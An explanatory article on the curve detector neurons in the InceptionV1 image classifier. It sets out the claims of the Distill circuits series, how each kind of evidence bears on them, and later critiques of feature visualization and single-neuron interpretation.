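# Curve detectors in InceptionV1: do the neurons detect curves, and do other vision models learn them?

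## What are the curve detectors, and what exactly is claimed about them?

Curve detectors are neurons in image-recognition networks that each respond to curved lines and boundaries in a particular orientation. The best-studied ones are ten neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google published in 2014. In 2020 and 2021, a group at OpenAI including Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Chris Olah argued that these neurons detect curves, that people can work out how they do it from the network's weights, and that other vision models learn similar neurons. The group used curves as a test case in a larger disagreement about whether individual parts of a neural network have meanings that people can state.

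The work appeared in Distill, an online machine learning journal, as part of a series on "circuits" that mixed short exploratory articles with invited criticism. The series opened on 10 March 2020 with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a general essay that used the curve neurons as its first example. *Curve Detectors*, published later that year, described how the neurons behave. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), published on 30 January 2021, described how the network builds them. The team had started with a single paper and later split it by topic into three, but the series does not include the third, which was to compare the neurons across models.

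### The network and its neurons

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. It takes in an image as a grid of pixels and transforms that grid through a stack of layers. In a convolutional layer, a small window slides across the grid. At every position, the layer multiplies the numbers under the window by a set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and adds up the products. Each such set of weights is called a filter, and "neuron" here means one filter. Because the layer applies the same filter at every position, a neuron produces a map of values for an image rather than a single number.

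If a₁, a₂, … are the numbers under the window, w₁, w₂, … the weights, and b a constant that training also sets, then the neuron's value at that position is

z = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …  and its activation is max(0, z).

The value z is the pre-activation. The second step, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces every negative value with zero. A neuron can therefore output zero because z was slightly below zero or because something in the image made z strongly negative, and only the pre-activation shows which. Each layer takes earlier layers' maps as input, so a neuron in a later layer depends on a larger patch of the image and can respond to more complicated patterns.

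Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced the design in *Going deeper with convolutions* with GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network now called InceptionV1. It has around 10,000 neurons, 1,056 of them in the first five layers. The ten curve neurons are in the fifth layer, 3b. Szegedy and colleagues built the network for the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in recognizing and locating objects (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The dataset has more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, including "sea snake", "sandwich" and "vase" (*Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection*, 2016). Training compares the network's predictions with the correct categories and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. No category is "curve", and nothing in the procedure rewards a neuron for finding one. The curve neurons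 presumably formed because they help to tell the categories apart.

According to Olah and colleagues, the ten neurons respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each has a preferred orientation and fires less as a curve rotates away from it. Orientation covers the full 360 degrees because a curve, unlike a straight line, looks different after half a turn, so a neuron that responds to arches should not respond to bowls. The neurons also fire somewhat more when the two sides of the curve differ in color and when short lines stand perpendicular to it, like the teeth of a comb. InceptionV1 has simpler curve neurons in the two layers before 3b, and the layer after 3b has a few that are more specialized.

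### The dispute over meaningful neurons

A deep neural network is usually described as combining edges into shapes and shapes into objects. Researchers who accepted this description tended to find meaningful neurons unremarkable, and they had published examples of detectors for eyes, heads, and cars. Others doubted the whole description for several reasons.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people and networks classify objects by shape or by texture. The experiment used image blending to make 1,280 pictures in which the two cues pointed to different categories, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and asked people and networks to name the object. Among the answers that matched either cue, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, while 68.8% of the answers from GoogLeNet, the network that contains the curve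 detectors, matched the texture. This result does not rule out shape detectors, because the experiment measured only the final answer, and a network can compute shapes in an early layer and still give texture more weight at the end.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the texture finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They objected that the blended pictures spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and that the "texture" still contained bits of contour. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. A standard ResNet-50, another convolutional network, kept 80% of its accuracy after they smoothed away texture, but only 28% after they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. A curve with a radius of 60 pixels is roughly a local shape in this sense, so the later result fits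 better with the claim that curve detectors exist than the earlier one does, though neither study examined a curve neuron.

A second ground for doubt was that neurons with a clear meaning might not matter much. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, switched off neurons one at a time, a procedure called ablation, and recorded how much worse the network became. They also scored each neuron for class selectivity:

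(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the neuron's average activity for its favorite category and μ_rest its average for all the others. In networks for two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, removing highly selective neurons did no more damage than removing unselective ones. The team concluded that explaining networks through selective single neurons "may be misleading". *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that the average hides the effect: removing one neuron barely changes overall accuracy but tends to do significant damage to a few categories. For curves the exchange is less decisive than it looks. A curve detector would probably score low on class selectivity, since clocks, wheels and cups all have curves, and Morcos and colleagues said openly that they had not measured selectivity for features.

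Some neurons that seemed meaningful had also turned out to matter less than claimed. The best-known was the "sentiment neuron", a unit in a language model whose activation seemed to track whether a review was positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that removing it barely affected a sentiment classifier, and that the classifier did better with 100 random neurons than with the sentiment neuron. In vision models, a 2013 study had already found single neurons no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts.

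The two camps did not always disagree about the same thing. Olah and colleagues complained that people lacked clear words for the difference between "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" and an object detector. (The argument over single neurons has since moved largely to language models, where Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found neurons to be as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, the separate models that researchers train to break a layer's activity into simpler parts.)

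*Zoom In* answered the doubts with three claims, which its authors called speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study rigorously.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. This is universality.

A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and a single neuron is the simplest case. In the essay's glossary, a feature is meaningful if it genuinely responds to a property of the input that someone can put into words, even if the response is noisy. Olah and colleagues did not claim that every neuron is meaningful in this sense. They described one in a later layer of InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and called such neurons polysemantic. They modeled their list of claims on three that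 the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the third of which was badly wrong.

### Why curves?

Nearly everyone agreed that the first layer of a vision model learns edge detectors (Gabor filters), but many doubted that models learn detectors for ears or faces. Curve detectors are close to the boundary between the accepted and disputed claims, since they are only a modest step beyond edge detectors. Curves are also easier to test than dog heads, because an experimenter can draw as many as needed and control the radius, angle and color of each. The curve detectors are in layer 3b, which is close enough to the input that one can trace every connection back to the pixels.

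The choice of curve detectors limits what the work can show. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), another article in the series, lists them among the unsurprising features, since biologists had already found them in the visual cortex of animals. A convincing case for curve detectors would refute the view that no neuron past the first layer has a clear meaning, but it would give much less support to claims about neurons that detect ears or faces. The team had a similarly modest stated hope of persuading skeptics that at least curve detectors exist, or else finding out more precisely where they disagreed.

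### The four claims

It is fairly easy to show that when one of these neurons fires strongly, the image contains a curve. *Curve Detectors* went beyond this correlation by making four claims, and a neuron can satisfy some of them but not others.

Causality is the claim that the neurons respond to curves themselves, not to something that tends to appear with them. Suppose one of the neurons were a clock detector. Most clocks are round, so it would fire for many curves in ImageNet, and the images that activate it most would look much like those for a curve detector. To tell which it detects, an experimenter has to test curves and clocks separately, for instance with a bare arc on a plain background and a clock in a square case. If the neuron fired for the square clock but not for the arc, the claim would be false.

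The generality claim is that the neurons should respond to curves across a wide range of radii, largely regardless of color, brightness and texture. A neuron would count against this claim if it fired for a dark arc on a pale background but not when the colors were swapped, or if it responded at a radius of 60 pixels but hardly at all at 40 or 80. Because "wide" and "largely" have no numbers attached, it would be debatable whether a partial failure contradicts the claim.

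Purity is the claim that the neurons are not polysemantic, meaning that they have no meaningful second function. A kind of image unrelated to curves, such as fur, would refute this if it reliably excited one of the neurons, and the case would be stronger if later layers used that response. A neuron that detected both curves and fur would pass the test of causality but fail this one. The team did not count weak responses to straight edges and angles as a second function, because it regarded them as a natural by-product of the way the network computes curves. That exemption is reasonable only if the weights provide independent evidence for it; otherwise almost any awkward response could be explained away as a by-product.

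The family claim is that the curve neurons together cover every orientation, and that each detects a rotated version of the same feature. A range of angles at which no curve neuron responds would refute the claim of full coverage. The claim of a shared feature could be tested by rotating an image that excites one neuron. If that neuron's response faded and no neuron tuned to a nearby orientation began to respond, the claim would be false.

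All four claims depend on what counts as a curve detector. Olah and colleagues exclude neurons that use curves to find a larger shape, such as a circle, a spiral, an S-curve or an hourglass. A circle contains arcs of every orientation, so a circle detector has no preferred angle, whereas a curve detector should stop responding when the image is turned. They also exclude neurons for lines and for sharp corners. There is no sharp boundary between these shapes and curves, because a straight line is the limit of a curve as the radius grows, and a corner has its whole bend at a single point. A reasonable requirement is that activation rises as the shape gets closer to a true arc. Neurons that respond to parts of objects can also be hard to classify. The team preferred to call one neuron in the layer after 3b a detector of tilted circles, because the images that excite it show the rims of cups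 and pans from an angle, although it looks at first like an upward-facing curve detector with some odd extra responses.

None of the four claims is that InceptionV1 needs these neurons to classify images. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, thought this was the question to ask and used curves to illustrate it. If single curve neurons matter, removing them should lower accuracy on images with round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. If the network relies more on curve information spread over many neurons, removing the corresponding direction should lower accuracy more. If neither removal had much effect on accuracy, the network could still contain genuine curve detectors, but they would explain little of what it does.

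### Universality and the seven arguments

Universality is a fifth claim, independent of the other four. Those four could hold for InceptionV1 and no other network, and researchers could also find the same ten neurons in every network and misread them each time. A competent vision model with no curve family in any layer would count against universality, at least in its strong form. Finding neurons in two models that fire for the same images is not enough to establish universality, because the neurons may detect different things. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector, which would correlate strongly. They called their own evidence for universality anecdotal and thought that research on circuits could survive if the claim proved false.

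*Zoom In* offers seven arguments that the neurons detect curves. It was published before the four claims and does not sort the arguments by claim. *Curve Detectors* later linked feature visualization to causality, drawn stimuli to generality, and the sorting of real images to purity. The other entries in the table are based on what each argument tests.

| Argument | What the researcher does | Claim it supports |
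|---|---|---|
| 1. Feature visualization | Optimizes an image to excite the neuron as much as possible | Causality, purity |
| 2. Dataset examples | Inspects the ImageNet images that excite the neuron strongly or moderately | Purity |
| 3. Synthetic examples | Draws curves of varying orientation, curvature and background, and also lines and corners | Generality, purity |
| 4. Joint tuning | Rotates images that excite one neuron and records when the next one responds | Family |
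| 5. Feature implementation | Reads the method of detection from the incoming weights | Causality, purity |
| 6. Feature use | Checks whether later neurons that rely on the curve neurons detect curved things | Purity |
| 7. Handwritten circuits | Sets weights by hand according to that method and compares the behavior | Causality |

The second, third and fourth arguments come from visual neuroscience. The last three require the full set of weights, which nobody has for an animal brain. All seven concern only InceptionV1, so universality requires separate evidence. Even for InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues accepted that the neurons might fire for some other kind of stimulus, as long as it was rare or had only a weak effect.

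## Do these neurons respond to curves, or to something that accompanies them?

The OpenAI team tested whether the curve neurons detect curves or objects that tend to have them, such as clocks, by recording the neurons' responses to optimized images, photographs and drawings. Much of this work concerns one neuron, 3b:379 (channel 379 of layer 3b), because some of the experiments took a lot of manual work. The team thought the main findings would also apply to the other nine.

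### Optimized images

Feature visualization starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation. Olah and colleagues consider the result causal evidence, because everything in the finished image comes from changes that increased the activation. Ordinary photographs cannot provide this evidence because features appear together in them. A neuron that fires at a photograph of a clock could be responding to the rim, the numerals or the hands. For the curve neurons, the procedure reliably produced curves.

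The team repeated the optimization with a diversity term, which optimizes several images at once and favors images that excite the neuron in different ways. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* uses the same technique to look for a second preferred pattern, since some of the images should show signs of one if it exists. The images for the curve neurons again showed only curves. This is good evidence against a second kind of stimulus that excites them about as much as curves do, but weaker evidence against one that excites them moderately, because the optimization looks for the strongest response. The team acknowledged this gap and used photographs to fill it.

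Other researchers doubt that optimized images show what a neuron does in ordinary use. Leavitt and Morcos considered this assumption misleading and thought the method encourages it. They borrowed an example from the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which a neuron detects random noise, like the static on an untuned television. The single most probable noise image is plain gray, so an optimizer may return a gray square, which looks nothing like static.

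The causal claim also needs a qualification, because part of what appears in an optimized image may come from constraints added to make it look more natural. Without them, the optimization tends to give noisy images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) raised this concern in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* and measured how much the images help people. They showed ten participants reference images for a channel of InceptionV1 and asked which of two new photographs would also excite it strongly. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized references and 92% with photographs that excited the channel, where guessing would give 50%. In a second experiment with the same kind of display, 23 people scored 72% with optimized references and 91% with photographs. The test gives photographs some advantage, since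 the images to be judged were photographs too. Still, it suggests that optimized images are informative but a poor substitute for real ones. Five of the 45 channels in the first experiment were in layer 3b, but channel 379 was not one of them.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the causal claim more directly. If optimized images reveal what makes a unit fire, they should help people predict how covering part of a photograph changes the unit's response. The team took photographs that strongly excited a unit, made two copies of each with a 90-pixel square in different places, and asked 323 crowd workers which copy excited the unit more. Seeing optimized images raised accuracy from 60% to about 67%, and reference photographs helped about as much. A simple rule, always choosing the copy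 whose square hid the less varied patch, scored 63%.

This result does not carry over easily to curve neurons. Each InceptionV1 layer of this kind runs filters of several sizes in parallel branches. Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units only from the 3×3 and pooling branches, but the curve detectors use 5×5 filters. Performance also varied between units, from near chance for most to high for a few. A unit whose images all show an arc at one angle might well be among the easier units, but the experiment did not test that.

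The most severe criticism came from Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*. They first built networks whose optimized images were misleading. In InceptionV1, they added a small circuit that distinguished photographs from optimization images with 99.49% accuracy and switched a unit's input depending on the image type. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its optimized image showed a donut. When they did this to the whole final layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, ResNet-50, they gave all 512 units of one layer nearly identical optimized images with no loss of accuracy. These experiments prove that a unit's optimized image can differ from what the unit ordinarily responds to, but the researchers built the networks to produce this mismatch.

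Geirhos and colleagues then took an unmodified InceptionV1 and, for each category, compared the activity that photographs caused in every layer with the activity caused by the optimized image for that category's output unit. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the activity caused by a category's photographs differed from that caused by its optimized image about as much as from that caused by photographs of other categories. The optimized image therefore excites the output unit largely by a different route than photographs do. They checked only output units, which are at the end of the network. The curve neurons have only a few layers before them, which presumably leaves less room for a separate route.

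The same paper includes a proof that the extremes of a function reveal very little about the rest of it. Suppose someone knows which images give a neuron its highest and lowest values, f_max and f_min, and wants to predict its value on a new image. Guessing halfway between the two can never be wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no way of reading the two extreme images guarantees a smaller error. For any network there is another with the same extremes on which the prediction is at least that far off. This rules out feature visualization as sufficient evidence by itself. It does not count against a neuron that researchers have also measured on images between the extremes, and Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommended using optimized images to explore rather than to confirm, always alongside dataset samples. (They added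 that the samples are not foolproof either, since other researchers had altered a network to change its top dataset images while leaving its optimized images alone.)

The optimized images show that a curve is enough to make the curve neurons fire very strongly, but not whether curves account for the neurons' activity on photographs.

### Photographs across the activation range

Across ImageNet, the pre-activation of 3b:379 averages about −200, and the neuron fires in 11% of cases. Positive activations become exponentially rarer as they get larger. The team randomly sampled images from the whole range of activations and cropped each to the patch that can affect the neuron.

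The strongest activations came from curves that resembled the neuron's optimized image. Weak activations came from imperfect curves, such as ones that were too flat or slightly off in orientation. Activations near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, along with some curves about 45 degrees off. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. This last result is some evidence that the neuron responds to curves themselves, because a detector for an object that merely tends to have curves would have no obvious reason to be most strongly inhibited by curves facing the wrong way.

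However, the activation for a crop is a single number and does not reveal which part of the crop was responsible. Many of the images that excited 3b:379 most were in fact clocks. To find out whether the rim or some other part of the clock mattered, the team used attribution. If aᵢ is the activation of a neuron at one position in layer 3a and wᵢ the weight from it to 3b:379, then

attribution of input i = aᵢ × wᵢ.

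These products, plus the constant b, add up approximately to the pre-activation, so the method divides that value among the neuron's inputs. The sum is approximate because the curve neurons receive their input through an intermediate step that reduces the number of channels, and multiplying the weights through that step ignores one ReLU, as Olah and colleagues note.

A list of products for hundreds of neurons is hard to read, so the team took the products' absolute values and used feature visualization to create images that would excite the 3a neurons in the same proportions. These images showed curves, and the team concluded that the curves in the photographs, rather than some correlated object, made the neuron fire.

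There are two reasons to be cautious about this drawing. First, taking absolute values includes inhibitory inputs along with excitatory ones, so a visible curve might have inhibited the neuron. Second, 3b:379 gets much of its input from simpler curve neurons in 3a. If one of those fired for something that was not a curve, the drawing would probably still contain a curve, because the optimization produces curves for such neurons. Attribution can therefore show that 3b:379 relied on the curve neurons in 3a, but it assumes that those neurons detect curves.

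### The hand-labeled images

Without seeing the neuron's activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into four classes: curves in the preferred orientation that crossed most of the image, imperfect curves with at least one significant defect, images with no curve, and opposing curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. The team had drawn the same number of images from each 100-unit bin of the activation range, so that rare strong activations were well represented. The classes separated cleanly by activation, and images that made the neuron fire strongly almost always contained a curve.

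The neuron is usually silent, though, and usually fires weakly when it does fire. Most of the images classified as curves activate it weakly or not at all, so by a count of cases it hardly looks like a curve detector. The team attributed this at least partly to labeling errors combined with the rarity of curves. As an invented example, if one crop in 1,000 contained a clear curve and the labeler wrongly marked 1% of the rest as curves, about eleven crops in 1,000 would be labeled as curves, ten of them wrongly. For this reason the team did not publish a precision-recall curve, the usual graph of the share of a detector's hits that are correct against the share of true cases it finds.

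The researchers proposed weighting each case by how strongly the neuron fires, because a large activation affects later neurons a lot and an activation of zero doesn't affect them. If an activation x has probability p(x), it contributes x·p(x) to the neuron's expected value, or average output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. The researchers called the measure conservative because some operations in the network favor strong activations even more, such as max pooling, which keeps only the highest value in a neighborhood.

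The exponential shape explains how rare activations can matter this much. Suppose the activations above zero follow an exponential distribution exactly. The strongest fraction q of firings then supplies a share q(1 − ln q) of the expected value. The top 19% of firings therefore supply about half of it, and for a neuron that fires 11% of the time, those firings make up only about 2% of all cases. The top 1% of firings supply only under 6%. To show that the neuron mostly detects curves, the images that activate it moderately need to be curves too, even if those that activate it most strongly are unmistakably curves.

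The weighting is reasonable, but it still leaves 45% of the neuron's output for images that Cammarata put in the other two classes. The team attributed this 45% to labeling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire, but measured neither. Cammarata was the only labeler, so his error rate can't be estimated by comparing his labels with someone else's. If his labels were right and those images had something in common, the 45% would be large enough to hide a second function.

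The team partly answered this by making attribution drawings for images that excited 3b:379 but that Cammarata had not labeled as curves. Many of the drawings showed subtle curves. After looking at hundreds of curved images, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and could not tell faint curves from illusions. The team suggested that in these cases the neuron was a "superhuman curve detector".

That may be true, but the reasoning is partly circular. The images were labeled blind so that the labels would not depend on the network, and here they are overruled on the basis of a drawing made from the network's own activations. Relabeling images on which the neuron fired can also only increase the agreement between the labels and the neuron. A fairer check would be for a second person to look for the faint curves without seeing the drawings. Until then, the 55% is a rough estimate, probably too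 low if the drawings are right.

### Rotated photographs

The team tested whether the neurons form a family by rotating photographs that excited one neuron and recording the responses of all ten. Each neuron's response followed a rough bell curve around its preferred angle, and as one neuron's response fell, another's rose. Together the ten covered the circle, apart from some gaps. Unlike the neurons in 3b, the simpler curve neurons in the two layers before it also respond to a curve turned by 180 degrees, a weak response the team called an echo.

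These joint tuning curves are good evidence that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing. They are weaker evidence that this thing is a curve, because rotating a photograph of a clock also rotates the numerals and the hands. Ten detectors for something that accompanies curves, each tuned to a different angle, would produce the same tuning curves.

### Drawn curves and angles

Drawings avoid this problem because they can show a curve and nothing else. The team rendered arcs at many orientations and curvatures and measured how each neuron responded. The best arcs for 3b:379 had about the same orientation and curvature as its optimized image, and raised its activation up to 24 standard deviations above its ImageNet average. That average comes mostly from images without a suitable curve, so some photographs may excite the neuron as much as the drawings do. Still, a bare arc is enough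 to excite it, which rules out the simplest version of the clock hypothesis. The neuron also tolerated a wide range of radii and responded similarly whether the shapes were filled or colored. *Curve Circuits* later used similar drawings to compare the natural neurons with hand-built ones, and found that the two behaved approximately alike.

More tightly bent arcs excited the neuron over a wider range of orientations. The team's explanation was that tighter arcs contain curves in more directions. Straight edges in a narrow band of orientations also excited the neuron somewhat, which raised the possibility that it responds to any shape with the right orientation.

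To test whether the neurons respond to curves themselves, the team drew angles made of two straight arms. A neuron responded when either arm lined up with the tangent of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to that curve. The team then gradually rounded the angles into arcs. The peak response rose at every step, as expected of a curve detector but not of an edge or corner detector. This is perhaps the clearest result in the behavioral work, although it covers only one series of shapes. The team acknowledged that they could not systematically render every possible shape.

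Barely perceptible changes to the orientation or curvature of a drawn arc sometimes changed the response by several standard deviations. The team described the neurons as fragile, and said that the same problem affects other families, as early as the edge detectors in the second layer. They had no remedy, and suspected that changing individual pixels, rather than just two properties of an arc, would reveal worse cases. This fragility does not suggest that the neuron detects some other natural object. But it limits the claim of generality, because the tolerance for different radii is a broad pattern with sharp local exceptions, and an artificial pattern with no visible curve might still excite the neuron.

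### Combing

The optimized images also show that the neurons prefer short perpendicular lines along the curve, which a plain curve detector would not need. The team called this preference combing. Line detectors in InceptionV1 and curve neurons in other models show it too. When the team used attribution drawings to trace curves in photographs, combing added unwanted perpendicular lines along the traced edges.

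The team listed several possible explanations and found no clear favorite:

- Many curves in modern surroundings have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face.
- Combing might let the network use curve detectors to help detect fur.
- Perpendicular lines might contrast more sharply with the curve than a plain background does.
- Combing might be a by-product of a convenient way to build the detectors.

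The team's claims about the neurons would be weaker if training on clocks and wheels produced the preference, or if the neurons help detect fur. In the first case, the neurons would have picked up something that accompanies curves, although their responses to bare arcs show that they don't depend on it. In the second, they would have something close to a second function, whereas the team's purity claim is that they have only one.

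The fourth and most detailed explanation is that the extra lines in the optimized images come from the way the network is wired. A curve detector has to distinguish a single curve from a texture of parallel lines, so parallel lines beside the curve should reduce the detector's activation, but only up to a point. A direct negative weight has no such limit. Instead, neurons for perpendicular lines could excite the curve detector, and parallel lines could suppress those neurons. Because a ReLU cannot go below zero, parallel lines could at most remove that excitation. The team had some support for this idea from an earlier layer, where perpendicular lines inhibit edge detectors. Examining the weights could confirm the explanation.

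## How does the network compute curves, and is one neuron the right unit?

The weights partly support the wiring explanation of combing. Layer conv2d2, two layers before 3b, contains neurons that respond to a long line with several short lines sticking out at right angles. The team called them combed edges. *Curve Detectors* attributes part of the combing effect to them, because the network uses them to build its later curve neurons. This doesn't explain why combed edges form, so fur and clock faces remain possible reasons.

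### From edges to curves

The path from the pixels to the ten neurons runs through five layers. Most neurons in the first, conv2d0, detect edges or color contrast. An edge filter responds to a change from dark to light at one angle and usually has a partner with weights of the opposite sign, which responds to a change from light to dark. Neurons in the second layer, conv2d1, add these partners together, so they respond to an edge at a given angle whichever side is darker. The curve detectors' invariance to brightness probably begins here.

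In conv2d2, a 3×3 window lets neurons combine edges at neighboring positions. About a quarter of the layer's neurons respond to lines. Others detect tiny curves by combining short edges at gradually changing angles. Some of these respond most strongly to several arcs with the same orientation and increasing radii, and the team believed that these "concentric curves" help later neurons respond to curves with a wide range of radii. Layer 3a has detectors for single curves, and 3b combines those with lines to form the ten main detectors.

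The curve neurons in conv2d2 and 3a also respond weakly to curves rotated 180 degrees from those that excite them most. This is unsurprising, because a short piece of an arch and a short piece of a bowl both look much like a horizontal line. The connections between 3a and 3b show how the network removes this response.

### The weights between early and later curves

Each 3b curve neuron has a 5×5 grid of weights for every neuron in 3a. Olah and colleagues found that when an early curve detector and a 3b detector have the same orientation, the large positive weights between them form an arc, surrounded by zero or small negative weights. The 3b neuron is therefore excited by small curves tangent to its preferred arc at each point along it. If the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. If its orientation differs only slightly from the 3b neuron's,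 the positive weights are often larger on the side of the arc that better matches the early detector's orientation.

An example with invented numbers shows why the neuron needs both positive and negative weights. In this example, a 3b neuron that prefers arches has only two inputs, an arch detector A and a bowl detector B. Five cells of its grid form an arch: the middle three cells of the second row and the two end cells of the third. In those cells the weight is +1 for A and −0.5 for B. All other weights are zero, and the constant is −0.5.

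Suppose A outputs 1 at each point of an arch, 0.4 on a straight line and 0.2 on a bowl, and B outputs 0.2, 0.4 and 1 for the same three shapes, in that order. An arch passes through all five cells. A horizontal line along the second row passes through only the middle three, and so does a bowl whose ends turn up into the first row.

| Shape | Input from A | Input from B | Constant | z | Activation |
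|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 × 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.5 | −0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Straight line | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 | 3 × 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bowl | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 3 × 1 × (−0.5) = −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.4 | 0 |

The order matches that of the photographs for 3b:379. Without the negative weights from B, the bowl would score 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the neuron would have an echo of its own.

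The line gets a small positive score because it overlaps part of the arc and so produces part of the same excitation. This supports the team's decision not to count weak responses to edges against purity.

Reading the weights also helps check an assumption behind the attribution drawings, that the curve neurons in 3a really detect curves. A researcher can examine the weights of those neurons in the same way, then those of each earlier layer, back to the pixels.

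When two curve detectors prefer orientations that differ by some angle, their weight grids are roughly the same except for a rotation by that angle. Olah and colleagues call this an equivariant circuit. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020), another article in the series, presents it as a general tendency of networks to learn many transformed copies of one feature. InceptionV1's design doesn't require this symmetry, because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position but not at every angle. The symmetry is therefore better evidence for a family of curve detectors than the rotated photographs were. It can only be approximate, because a 5×5 grid maps exactly onto itself only when rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees.

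### The hand-built network

If this account is correct, someone should be able to build working curve detectors from it without copying the original weights. Olah's 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describe a small Python program that does this. It sets the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. Cammarata extended the work for *Curve Circuits*.

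The program combines edge filters into rough lines, rough lines into proper lines and early curves, and those into the final curves. At each step, a neuron gets positive weights from earlier shapes that lie tangent to its own, and each family consists of rotated copies of one design. These few rules reproduce the main behavior of the natural circuit, even though it has around 50,000 weights. The hand-built neurons approximately match the natural ones on drawn curves, but they handle color and texture less well, for which the natural circuit has additional neurons.

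The reimplementation shows that the method is sufficient to detect curves. InceptionV1's own weights have the same arrangement, so it probably detects curves mainly in this way. But the comparison used drawn arcs, the kind of stimulus the method was designed for, so the two networks could still respond differently to other images, such as fur. The comparison also doesn't show whether later layers would work equally well with the hand-built neurons. Testing that would require substituting them into InceptionV1 and measuring the classifier's accuracy on photographs.

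Olah and colleagues did not understand the role of the many small weights. They saw no sign that these weights make the neurons fire for anything other than curves, but small weights can add up. A thousand inputs that each contribute 0.01 have the same total effect as ten that each contribute 1. According to Olah's slides, the team understood about 80% of the neurons in the early layers, so some of the small weights presumably come from neurons the team did not understand.

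The other gap is the ReLU that the published grids leave out, in the intermediate step between 3a and the 5×5 filters. If W₁ holds the weights into that step and W₂ those out of it, the network computes (leaving out the constants)

z = W₂ · max(0, W₁a),

whereas the published grids show the product W₂W₁. The two agree only when the intermediate values are positive. Suppose one of those values is A − B, and it excites the 3b neuron with a weight of 1. For the bowl in the example above, A − B is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The product of the weights implies that the bowl inhibits the neuron by 0.8 at that point, but the ReLU replaces −0.8 with zero, so the bowl only fails to excite it. Some of the apparent inhibition in the grids may therefore be weaker than it looks. The strongly negative pre-activations that 3b:379 has for opposing curves indicate that much of it is real.

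### What later neurons do with curves

The later neurons that rely on the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces. Olah and colleagues found that these neurons use the curves as expected. A circle detector, for example, needs curves of different orientations at different points around its center. This is fairly weak evidence for purity, because researchers have to identify the later neurons with the same kinds of images they used for the curve detectors, and they choose which connections to examine.

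Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, asked what justifies such choices and automated them. They score each kernel, the grid of weights between two neurons, by how strongly it affects a chosen neuron. They then delete the low-scoring kernels without retraining and check whether the neuron's responses to 2,000 ImageNet images still correlate with its original responses. They tested 60 neurons in each of several networks, including an Inception model.

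For one neuron in AlexNet, an older image classifier, 13 of 12,864 kernels were enough for a high correlation. Other neurons degraded quickly as pruning continued. Hamblin and colleagues also separated a circle detector's circuit into excitatory and inhibitory parts, similar to the division in the curve weights.

The study supports the idea that a small circuit can account for most of a neuron's behavior. Choosing kernels by their estimated effect preserved the responses better than choosing them by size, which is a reason for caution about diagrams of the largest weights. Correlation only measures whether two sets of responses rise and fall together, so a pruned circuit could score well even if all its activations were too small.

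A later neuron that uses curves can be hard to interpret. For example, the team called neuron 4a:406 a detector of tilted circles because it responds to the rims of cups and pans. A tilted rim looks like an ellipse, which contains arcs of every orientation, so a rim detector should respond to curves at more than one angle. Tests with drawn curves alone would have made 4a:406 look polysemantic.

### Gaps and double curves

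The ten neurons leave two large gaps in their coverage of the circle among curves facing one way, and smaller gaps on the opposite side. *Curve Detectors* attributes the gaps partly to "double curve" detectors, other neurons in the layer that respond to curves at two very different orientations. This is awkward for the original claims, because the team can fill the gaps only by counting neurons that appear to fail the test of purity.

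Superposition would explain both the gaps and the double curves. Suppose neuron P responds to curves at 90 and 200 degrees, and neuron Q to curves at 90 and 310. Each neuron is ambiguous by itself, but when both fire, the curve is probably at 90 degrees. The layer's detector for 90 degrees would then be a direction across two neurons, and nobody would find it by examining neurons one at a time.

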